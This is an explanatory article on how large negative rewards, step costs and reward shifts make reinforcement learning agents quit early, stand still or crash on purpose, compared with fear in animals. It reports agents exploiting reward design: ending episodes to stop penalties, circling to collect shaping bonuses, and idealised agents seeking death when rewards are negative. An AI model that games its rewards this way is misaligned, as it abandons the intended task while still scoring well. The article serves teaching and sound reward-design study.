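# Large negative rewards and overcautious behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

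## How reinforcement learning works and what fear-induced narrowing means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Designers who want an agent to avoid an outcome, such as a crash, commonly attach a large negative reward to it. Agents trained this way often become overcautious and end their task early, stand still, or stop trying anything new. Animals under threat do similar things, which raises the question of whether heavy punishment makes an artificial learner timid and inflexible, as fear can make an animal.

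Research on artificial agents and research on animal fear use much of the same mathematics. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) argues that several formulas engineers devised to keep agents out of danger also describe anxiety and avoidance in people. The overlap is clearest in fear conditioning, where a person or animal learns that a cue predicts a shock. In the model presented in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023), the shock counts as −1, the learner's estimate for the cue falls below zero as shocks follow it, and the negative estimate represents fear. However, a shared equation is weak evidence of a shared condition, and it leaves open whether a penalised program changes its behaviour in the ways that fear changes an animal's.

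### Rewards, returns and policies

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's position or the pieces on a board, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may fix one action for each state or give every action a probability. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a goal or a crash. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0. This convention matters a lot in a task with many penalties, because termination cuts off all later rewards, including negative ones.

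What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards usually discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the further away it is. With γ at 0.9, rewards of −1, −1 and 10 give a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, so the prize outweighs the two small penalties before it. An agent with γ at 0 considers only its next reward. In an example of Murphy's with γ at 0.99, a prize of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With the same γ, a penalty of 10 counts as 8.6 if it is 15 steps away and as less if it is further away, so the agent gains a little by delaying it.

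The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The value of an action in a state is the average return it can expect after taking that action and then following its policy. Values depend on the policy as well as the state, so a narrow ledge has a high value for an agent that walks well and a low one for an agent that stumbles. Because values are averages, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100 lowers a value exactly as much as a certain loss of 1, and an agent that maximises its expected return gives no extra weight to rare disasters. Punishment usually takes the form of a negative reward, though whether a given reward acts as a punishment depends on what else the agent could have received.

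### The Q-learning update

Agents seldom know these values at the start and have to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, the standard introductory method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When the agent takes the action, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′, it revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term with "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the action's value as estimated from the latest step and the agent's previous estimate.

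A delivery robot at a doorway has an estimated value of 4 for going through, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. It goes through, hits the frame and receives a reward of −20. The episode continues, and the best action in its new position has an estimated value of 5. The error is −20 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = −19.5, so the new estimate for going through is 4 + 0.1 × (−19.5) = 2.05. If the collision had ended the episode, there would have been no future value to include. The error would have been −20 − 4 = −24, and the estimate would have dropped to 1.6.

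Repeated updates carry information backwards through the states. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares in which the agent moves up or down. Leaving by the bottom end earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. With a learning rate of 1 and all estimates starting at 0, the agent learns in the first episode only that stepping out of the bottom square is worth 1. In the second episode, its estimate for moving down from the middle square becomes 0.9, and in the third, its estimate for moving down from the top square becomes 0.81.

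If a penalty of 1 replaces the prize at the bottom end, stepping out of the bottom square gets an estimate of −1, but the step leading into that square stays at 0. This is because the update uses only the best action available there, which is to turn round. A penalty the agent can still avoid at the last moment therefore does not spread backwards. Mahajan and Seymour discuss this property in connection with anxiety: a learner that assumes it will act well later is protected by that assumption, while one that expects its later efforts to fail comes to avoid places far from the danger. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the best next action with the one the agent actually takes, including random slips, so some of the penalty does spread back to the squares above.

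### Exploration

Each update changes only the estimate for the action the agent has just tried in a particular state. In the doorway example, suppose waiting outside has an estimate of 3. Before the collision, the robot went through the doorway because that action had an estimate of 4. The collision lowers that estimate to 2.05, so the robot now waits. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep waiting and the estimate for going through will stay at 2.05, even if the collision was a fluke. The guarantee that Q-learning reaches the correct values assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, that the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, and that the estimates are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair.

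The rule that an agent learns only about what it tries has two exceptions. First, Q-learning can use recorded experience from elsewhere, such as an older policy's, so the current agent need not have tried the action itself. Second, large systems store their estimates in a neural network, where all the estimates share parameters. An update after one collision therefore also shifts the estimates for other doorways, including ones the robot has never approached. This can prevent many collisions, but it can also wrongly lower the estimates for safe doorways.

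Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know well. The crudest method is to pick a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent picks the lower-rated one 5% of the time, however low its estimate. Single random steps tend to undo one another. Murphy describes a variant that repeats the random action for several steps, which gives the agent a better chance of getting somewhere new.

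Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, uses the estimates to set each action's probability, which is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The temperature τ sets how evenly the agent spreads its choices. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks an action rated 4.9 about 45% of the time when the alternative is rated 5.1, and almost never picks one rated 1 when the alternative is rated 9. The size of a penalty matters much more under softmax than under purely random exploration. At the same temperature, the robot, with waiting at 3 and the doorway at 2.05, would go through on about 28% of its visits. If the collision penalty had been 200 instead of 20, the same single update would have taken the doorway's estimate to −15.95, and the robot would go through about once in 170 million visits. Under the random rule, it would go through on 5% of visits with either penalty.

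A novelty bonus is an extra reward that the designer adds for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given state. The bonus shrinks as the agent repeats the action. This directs exploration towards unfamiliar actions, unlike random choice, which spreads it across all of them. But the other rewards still affect the agent's choice, so the bonus can bring the robot back to the doorway only if it is larger than the gap between the two estimates.

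### Policy gradients and local optima

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After the agent acts, training makes each choice more probable if the return that followed was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. Developers use these methods to train language models, treating the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy, these methods provably reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. That policy may not be the best one available. For example, a two-legged robot might be penalized for falling but not for standing still. Walking would bring far more reward, but it takes a dozen coordinated adjustments, and any one of them alone would tip the robot over. Training that moves only in the direction of immediate improvement can leave the robot standing still permanently.

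A motionless robot may also be behaving optimally. If the reward for walking is small and falls are frequent and heavily penalised, standing still has the highest return, and more training should not change that behaviour. A designer can't tell from watching the robot whether it is behaving optimally or has failed to learn a better policy, and has to compare its return with what other policies would get under the same rewards. The designer changes the training if another policy would get a higher return, and changes the reward if standing still is already the best policy.

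### Fear-induced narrowing

Fear-induced narrowing is the reduction, under threat, of what a person or animal attends to, considers and tries. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) reviews evidence from both people and animals. Rats that smelled a cat stopped what they were doing and began to assess the risk, while rats that met an actual cat ran for their burrows or froze. In similar experiments, human volunteers work on a task after hearing that a painful electric shock may come at any moment. Few shocks arrive, but the prospect draws attention away from the task and towards the senses, and the volunteers get better at detecting threats. Raymond and colleagues conclude that this state helps an individual detect and process danger at the expense of other demanding kinds of thinking. They call it anxiety, since many researchers reserve the word fear for threats that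 are near and certain, but narrowing can occur with either.

Fear-induced narrowing is often useful. A rat that keeps foraging next to a cat is likely to be caught, and Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015) point out in *The ecology of human fear* that freezing makes an animal harder to see while it gathers information. Narrowing becomes a problem when the situation calls for action. In the experiments that Yamamori and Robinson review, people who expected a future punishment became slower to act even when acting was the way to avoid it, and the effect was stronger in people with clinically significant anxiety.

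It is less certain how far threat reduces exploration in people. Laycock, Schofield and McCall (2024), in *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, cite earlier findings that threatened people try fewer options when solving problems and are slower to abandon a losing choice. They then ran a virtual reality test in which participants had to learn by experience which of four doors would take them furthest from danger in the long run. Those in the threatening version chose worse, took longer to improve and gave more weight to short-term gains. But they were also less likely to stick with the same door, so threat made their choices more erratic, whereas the earlier findings would have predicted more repetition.

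## What makes a reward a punishment

In a standard reinforcement learning exercise, an agent balances a pole upright on a moving cart. Designers can give +1 for every step the pole stays up and end the episode when it falls, or give 0 while the pole is up and −1 when it falls. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, keeping the pole up for 10 steps earns a return of 6.51 under the +1 scheme and −0.35 under the −1 scheme. Keeping it up for 20 steps earns 8.78 and −0.12. Staying up longer is better either way, so both schemes have the same best policy. A fall is a punishment even under the +1 scheme, which has no negative rewards, because the agent loses every reward it would have gone on to collect.

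A negative reward can be the best result available. If every stroke in golf counts as −1, a player who needs three strokes for a hole scores −3, which may be the best possible score on a long hole. A designer therefore can't tell from the sign of a reward whether it will act as a punishment.

### Event penalties, step costs and reward shifts

The phrase "large negative reward" can refer to three things. An event penalty is a negative reward for a particular event, such as −10 for a collision. A step cost is a negative reward at every time step until the episode ends, such as −0.1 for each tenth of a second a car spends on its journey. A reward shift adds the same constant to every reward in the task, as when a designer subtracts 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 so that they fall between −1 and 0.

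An event penalty lowers the reward for one outcome only, while a step cost penalises delay. Suppose a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in 20 steps or 2,000, so it has no reason to hurry. If a step cost of 1 replaces the reward for escaping, the return is −20 for the fast escape and −2,000 for the slow one. A reward shift changes every reward by the same amount, and in some tasks it doesn't change the best policy.

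### Shifting and scaling every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward changes the return as follows:

G′ₜ = (rₜ + b) + γ(rₜ₊₁ + b) + γ²(rₜ₊₂ + b) + …

G′ₜ = Gₜ + b(1 + γ + γ² + …)

G′ₜ = Gₜ + b/(1 − γ)

The last step uses the sum of a geometric series, which is 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1. The extra term does not depend on the state or the agent's actions, so every value changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. With γ at 0.9 and b at −1, every value falls by 1/0.1 = 10.

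A warehouse robot that works forever can spend its time in a busy aisle, for a reward of 2 per step, or a quiet one, for 0.5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the busy aisle is worth 20 and the quiet aisle 5. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these values to 10 and −5. Subtracting 3 instead makes every reward negative and changes the values to −10 and −25. The gap is 15 in all three cases, so the robot should always choose the busy aisle. A designer can therefore make every reward in such a task negative without changing what the agent should do, so the sign alone is weak evidence that a penalised agent is in anything like a state of suffering.

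Multiplying every reward by the same positive number k multiplies every return by k, which also leaves their order unchanged. A penalty of 100 with a prize of 10 therefore sets the same task as a penalty of 10 with a prize of 1. Sun, Han and colleagues combine the two results in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, stating that replacing each reward r with kr + b does not change the best policy. The returns under the two pole-balancing schemes are related in the same way. With γ at 0.9, the return under the +1 scheme is always 10 plus ten times the return under the −1 scheme.

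These results concern the best policy, and an agent that is still learning may behave differently when rewards are rescaled. Under softmax choice, multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10, so the agent picks lower-rated actions less often unless the designer also multiplies the temperature by 10. Sun and colleagues note that one kind of policy-gradient method needs a similar adjustment, in which the designer divides the learning rate by k when rewards are multiplied by k.

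### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards that vary by state, for example to reward an agent for getting closer to its goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can change the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that moves back and forth through four positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move, going forward gives 2 and going back gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 from each round trip, so without discounting it can collect more than 100 by never reaching the goal. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

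Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) presents the theorem that any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them. This is because the extra rewards cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when discounting has shrunk the loss to γΦ(s′). Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. Without discounting, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end of the episode.

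In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions add 3 to each forward move and subtract 3 from each backward one. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, the same as without the potentials. The theorem also covers the reward shift. If every state has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.9, the extra reward is 9 − 10 = −1 at every step, and every value falls by 10.

### Starting values

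A learning agent's estimates usually start at a fixed number near 0. A shift changes the true values but not this starting number. Wiewiora showed that in Q-learning, given the same experience, an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with its estimates higher by Φ(s). The two agents also choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as they do in greedy, ε-greedy and softmax action selection.

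In an endless task with γ = 0.9, shifting every reward by −1 has the same effect as starting every estimate 10 higher, and shifting by +1 has the same effect as starting 10 lower. Sun and colleagues extend this argument to agents that store their estimates in a neural network. The best policy stays the same, but the agent tries actions in a different order while learning, and a negative shift can make it explore more. The effect grows quickly with the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −1 is equivalent to raising the starting estimates by 100. A designer can cancel a shift of b by adding b/(1 − γ) to the starting estimates.

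### Why ending an episode counts as zero

The larger exception arises in tasks that can end. A designer who adds a constant b to the rewards normally changes only those before the end and leaves the terminal state's reward at 0. The shift then changes the return of a T-step episode by b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and b = −1, the change is −1 for one step, −4.1 for five steps, −8.8 for 20 steps and −10 for an episode that never ends. The shift acts as a penalty on every step, so short episodes lose less than long ones and the best policy can change.

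Suppose the warehouse robot can also leave the building, which takes one step, earns 0 and ends the episode. The values of its three options are then:

| Option | No shift | Shift of −1 | Shift of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy aisle | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Quiet aisle | 5 | −5 | −25 |
| Leaving | 0 | −1 | −3 |

With no shift, leaving is the worst option. With a shift of −1, it is better than the quiet aisle, and with a shift of −3, it is the best of the three. Leaving becomes the best option at a shift of about −2.2. The robot's work is as easy and useful as before, but every reward for staying is now below the 0 it receives after the episode ends.

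Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They define death as the point after which an agent observes nothing and does nothing, and show that an agent maximising its return treats death like a permanent state with a reward of 0. If such an agent knows how its environment works and no reward is negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it immediately, as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If all its rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

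Nobody can build these agents, and Martin and colleagues warn that real ones may behave differently. But the proof depends on a simple comparison with 0, which also applies to the warehouse robot. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since an agent that received them would have a reason to shut itself down once it became capable enough. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

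A designer can undo the effect by also shifting the reward for being dead, and the shaping theorem gives the amount. A shift of −3 with γ at 0.9 corresponds to a potential of 30 in every state except the end of the episode, where the potential must be 0 because no shaping rewards follow. The robot's last step then carries an extra reward of −30 instead of −3, equal to the total it would have lost from the shift by staying forever. Leaving is now worth −30, the quiet aisle −25 and the busy aisle −10, which restores the original order.

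### How large a penalty is

An event penalty applies to some outcomes and not others, so no general result guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Its effect depends on the other rewards in the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines this for nine reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. It compares the estimated undiscounted return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine functions.

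One of the seven had a penalty of 100 for hitting a vehicle. It also gave the car a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour ten times a second, so driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h added 18,000. Subtracting 100 for a crash and 1,000 for a second in the oncoming lane left 16,900, while a parked car scored 0. Parking would have scored higher only if the collision penalty had exceeded 17,000.

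Another reward function had a collision penalty of only 10, a step cost of 0.01 and a reward of 1 for arriving. Crashing scored −10.1, sitting still until time ran out scored −1, and a successful trip scored 0.8. The penalty of 10 made crashing worse than sitting still because it was large relative to the reward for arriving, whereas the penalty of 100 did not because it was small relative to the thousands of points available for speed.

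A third reward function, for driving among pedestrians, gave a successful trip a return of −31.4 because it slightly penalised every step and every change of speed. This was still a good result, since a car that sat still for the full two minutes scored −120 and a collision carried a penalty of at least 500. But if the car could have ended the episode immediately with a return of 0, that would have scored higher than arriving safely.

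An outcome is a punishment, then, when it leaves the agent with a lower return than it could have had from its other options, including ending the episode. Knox and colleagues use a calculation that puts a number on this. They find the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

p = (G_parked − G_crash)/(G_success − G_crash)

For the function with the collision penalty of 10, p is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.83, so driving is worthwhile only if more than 83% of trips succeed. Adding the same amount to all three returns, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves p unchanged. Raising the collision penalty alone from 10 to 100 raises p to 98%. The threshold also depends on the penalty for parking. A parked car loses 0.01 per step until time runs out, and without that penalty, driving would be worthwhile only if more than about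 93% of trips succeeded.

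## Ending the episode early and standing still

An agent that abandons its task, or never starts it, may have learned its reward function correctly. Under some reward functions, a long or risky attempt has a lower return than an alternative that ends quickly or incurs no penalty. Penalties on every step tend to cause quitting because continuing lowers the return. Agents tend to stand still when the penalties are for mistakes, since acting risks making one.

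### When the pit beats the goal

Suppose an agent is 30 steps from a goal worth +10 and 2 steps from a pit worth −1. Reaching either one ends the episode, and there is no discounting. With a step cost of 0.5, walking to the goal has a return of 10 − 15 = −5, and entering the pit has a return of −1 − 1 = −2. The pit is therefore the better choice. For a general step cost c, the two returns are equal when

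10 − 30c = −1 − 2c

which gives c = 11/28, or about 0.39. Below that cost the agent should walk to the goal, and above it the agent should enter the pit.

Reaching the goal earns 11 points more than falling into the pit, but with a penalty of 0.5 per step, the agent loses 14 more points walking to the goal than to the pit. The distance matters as much as the size of the step penalty. If the goal were 20 steps away instead of 30, walking to it would have a return of 0, and the agent would go there. The designer can also change the agent's choice by raising the reward for the goal above 13 or the penalty for the pit above 4. The larger pit penalty works only if the agent has no other quick way to end the episode.

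Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a well-known example in which the agent can also enter the pit by accident. The agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1, which serves as the pit. Another square is blocked, and it lies two squares to the left of the pit. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 10% of the time each. An agent that hits a wall or the blocked square stays where it is. Solving for the best policy at different step costs, without discounting, gives these results:

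| Step cost | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (a reward for each move) | Avoid both exits forever |
| 0 to 0.022 | Reach the goal without any risk of entering the pit |
| 0.022 to 0.045 | Accept some risk next to the pit, but otherwise take the long way round |
| 0.045 to 0.45 | Take the short route past the pit |
| 0.45 to 1.65 | Enter the pit on purpose from some squares |
| Above 1.65 | Go to the nearest exit from every square |

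Under the most cautious policy, when the agent is in the square between the pit and the blocked square, it keeps pushing into the blocked square. Most of these moves leave it where it is, and a slip can only carry it up or down, never into the pit. From that square it always reaches the goal, in 11.3 moves on average. If it heads straight up instead, the episode lasts 2.3 moves on average but ends in the pit 12% of the time. Pushing into the blocked square stops being worthwhile once the penalty per step reaches about 0.027.

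The highest threshold in the table also comes from this square. Without slips, going up and then right to the goal returns 1 − 2c, and stepping into the pit returns −1 − c. The pit is therefore better when c exceeds 2, and slips lower this threshold to 1.65. As the step penalty grows, this agent becomes less cautious, first accepting the risk of falling into the pit and then stepping into it deliberately. In fear-induced narrowing, by contrast, a greater threat usually makes an animal avoid danger more.

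### Idealised agents and death

The idealised agents that Martin and colleagues studied face the same choice, and they seek or avoid death according to the sign of their rewards. They do not need to represent death explicitly to do this. Such an agent assigns a probability to each observation it might receive next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies and receives no further observations. This outcome adds nothing to the expected return, so death has a value of 0.

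Martin and colleagues also studied an agent that has to learn how its environment works. They found that each time the agent survives a risky step, a safe environment looks more likely to it relative to the real one. Its estimate of the risk on the path it is following eventually approaches 0, even if the real risk remains. Only its own death could correct the estimate, but it can't learn after it dies. The agent may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

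Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the training program restarts the episode after each death and keeps what the agent has learned. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times and learn to estimate the value of falling accurately. If every step has a negative reward, the robot can learn to fall on purpose, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties.

### Termination bias in imitation learning

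An agent can also learn to quit when no designer has chosen a penalty. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, and a second network, called the discriminator, supplies the rewards. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert, and moves with a higher D get a higher reward. One common reward is log D, which is always negative because D is below 1, so it gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. Another is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, so it gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode.

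*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced the problem to the state after the episode ends, which usually has a reward of 0 by default. When rewards are negative, the agent can stop its losses by ending the episode, which later work calls termination bias. Positive rewards can lead to survival bias, where the agent has a reason to prolong the episode so that it keeps collecting them.

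Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate survival bias in a task where the expert makes two moves, from a first state to a second and then to the goal. A well-trained discriminator gives the first move a reward of about 0.30 and the second about 0.48. With γ at 0.99, copying the expert has a return of about 0.77. The agent can also go back from the second state to the first, for a reward near 0, and then repeat both moves. This longer route has a return of about 1.06, so the agent gains by delaying its arrival at the goal.

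The sign of the reward can have a large effect even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 for every move, which gave a simulated hopping robot the same positive reward at each step. The robot had no information about the expert, but it still reached about a third of the expert's score because the task mainly rewarded staying upright. A robot arm that had to finish its task quickly failed completely with a positive reward, despite 600 expert demonstrations. The arm learned the task when they let the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ended.

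Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested tasks in which an episode could end in failure as well as success. In one, the agent stood in a room with four doors. Opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one counted as a success. An agent with a constant negative reward and no expert data went to the nearest door. Jena and colleagues give its success rate as 25% in their text, which is what chance would predict, and as 38% in their table of results. The table also includes these results:

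| Task | Constant negative reward | Learned negative rewards | Learned rewards of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in an empty room | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | 38% | 93% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | 0% | 83% | 91% |
| Reach the goal and avoid lava | 65% | 85% | 97% |

In the empty room, the agent could end the episode only by reaching the goal, so trying to finish quickly led it to complete the task. In the task with two doors, opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed, and the agent with a constant negative reward never succeeded. Learned rewards mostly fixed this, whether or not they were always negative. Jena and colleagues favour rewards that can take either sign, but their advantage over learned negative rewards is only about two to seven of the 60 test runs per task.

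Neither solution worked everywhere. In the four-door task, Jena and colleagues' version of the method from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* succeeded only 26% of the time. They attribute this to the method not distinguishing between different ways of ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned about rewards of either sign. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent's moves from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early.

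Programs meant to implement the same method can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small test tasks in which the agent could either end the episode or keep moving between two states until time ran out. Every step was worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of a standard imitation method prolonged the episode in both tasks, so they matched the expert in the first and did worse than random choice in the second. A third ended the episode early in both, so it succeeded only in the second. A good score on one such task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

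Some designers deliberately use negative rewards to encourage an agent to end the episode early. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes a method that learns rewards from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. Its designers made all rewards negative in a landing task, where episodes usually ended in a successful landing. They used positive rewards by default in two fixed-length tasks, where the agent could not change when the episode ended.

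### Penalties in legged robots

Robots that learn to walk are especially prone to ending episodes early, because their designers penalise many aspects of movement and a fall usually ends the episode. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained four-legged robots using a reward with nine terms. Each second, a robot could earn at most 1.5 points for following its speed and turning commands. It lost four times the square of its vertical speed, and smaller amounts for things like jerky movements and high torque. At a vertical speed of 0.7 metres per second, the vertical-speed penalty alone was 1.96 points per second, more than the robot could earn by following its commands perfectly. If its body hit the ground, the episode restarted, and none of the nine terms penalised the fall itself.

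An agent that bounces and flails early in training can gain by falling over if the fall ends the episode and stops further penalties. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) warn that their four-legged robot might abandon its task or end the episode early if the penalties outweigh the task reward.

One common solution is to add up the rewards and penalties at each step and replace a negative total with zero. No step can then lower the return, so the robot gains nothing by ending the episode. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on the code that Rudin and colleagues released, includes this as an option called "only_positive_rewards", which is on by default in its *legged robot config*.

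However, clipping also discards information. Step totals of −0.5 and −20 both count as 0, so the robot gets no credit for reducing a large penalty until the total rises above 0. If it gets 0 at every step, it also has no reason to prefer staying upright to falling, although it can gain by finding movements with a positive total.

Margolis and Agrawal keep the total positive in a different way, by multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks as penalties grow:

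r = r_task × exp(0.02 × r_aux)

Here r_aux is the sum of the penalties, which is negative. If the task reward is 1 and the penalties total −50, simple addition gives −49, while this formula gives 0.37. If the penalties total −100, the formula gives 0.14. Larger penalties still reduce the reward, but the robot always gets some reward for making progress and loses it if it falls. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) also uses multiplication. Its robot gets a reward between 0 and 1 for moving efficiently within set limits, and the episode ends if it leaves them, so it has a reason to stay within them as long as it can.

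### When standing still is the best choice

A robot that falls on purpose is avoiding the cost of continuing. An agent with a zero-cost option can avoid the risk of failure by doing nothing. Suppose a car gets 10 for completing a trip, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving is better than parking when

10p − 100(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed 100/110, or about 91%. With a crash penalty of 1,000, p must exceed 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. The larger penalty reduces the acceptable crash rate from 1 trip in 11 to 1 in 101.

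Suppose the best available driving policy completes 95% of trips. With the smaller penalty, driving has an expected return of 4.5. With the larger one, its expected return is −40.5, so an agent that stays parked has learned the best policy.

Designers who want the agent to move can penalise it for standing still. *Agile But Safe* (2024) does this for a fast four-legged robot. The robot's reward includes a penalty of 100 for unwanted collisions, but also a penalty for waiting and a reward for speed.

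If the waiting penalty takes 50 points in total from a parked car and the crash penalty is 100, driving is worthwhile when the chance of success, p, exceeds (100 − 50)/110, or about 45%. If the parked car loses 100 points, driving is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0. If it loses more than 100, even a certain crash is better than staying parked. A penalty meant to get the agent moving can therefore make it crash on purpose to end the episode.

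### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published driving rewards have mostly had penalties that were too small to keep a dangerous car parked, as with the seven of nine functions in the audit by Knox and colleagues that favoured a crash. To compare the functions with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the success rate p at which driving and parking are equally good into a distance per crash:

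distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The 0.5 accounts for the half trip the car drives before it crashes. For the car in the previous example, a penalty of 100 allows one crash per 10 successful trips. If each trip is 1 km long, that is one crash every 10.5 km. A penalty of 1,000 allows one crash every 100.5 km.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine functions with crash rates estimated from police reports in the United States. One was a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, which assumed that alcohol made a crash 37 times as likely. Even the strictest function made driving worthwhile at a crash rate 2,000 times that of these drivers. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, so road safety standards do not apply to it.

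A much stricter standard of at most one crash per 100,000 km requires a crash penalty of about 1 million, if each trip is 1 km and each success earns a reward of 10.

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that such a penalty would stop the car from learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so the learning algorithm would correctly conclude that its current policy was too dangerous, and the car might never move again. The arithmetic supports this concern. With a reward of 10 for success and 0 for parking, driving is worthwhile only if the crash penalty is below 10p/(1 − p):

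| Trips completed | Largest crash penalty at which driving is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 95% | 190 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 |

Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start small and increase as the car's driving improves. In the example, a car that completes 80% of its trips would need a penalty below 40, and the designer could raise the penalty to just under 190 once the car completed 95%. The final penalty would match how bad a crash is, and the smaller ones would only be temporary aids to learning. They also suggest starting with a policy that already drives well.

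This is a reasonable answer to the objection, though Knox and colleagues support it with an argument, not a training experiment. It also works only if the car can become good enough to make driving worthwhile under the final penalty. With a penalty of 1 million, the car must complete more than 99.999% of its trips. If no available policy can do that, the car will stop driving when the penalty reaches its final value, which is the right choice under that reward.

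### Delay caused by discounting

Discounting, which gives later rewards and penalties less weight, can make an agent stand still even when it goes on to finish the task and faces no serious risk. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. The robot received its main reward only during the last second, so arriving early earned nothing extra. Walking incurred small penalties throughout, such as those for high torque and sudden movements. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target.

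Discounting can make an agent stand still before acting because it shrinks later penalties. Suppose a robot has 250 steps to reach a target and needs 100 of them for walking, with a penalty of 1 for each step it walks. With γ at 0.99, the discounted penalties total 63.4 if it starts immediately and 14.0 if it waits for 150 steps. The final reward is the same either way, so waiting gives the higher return.

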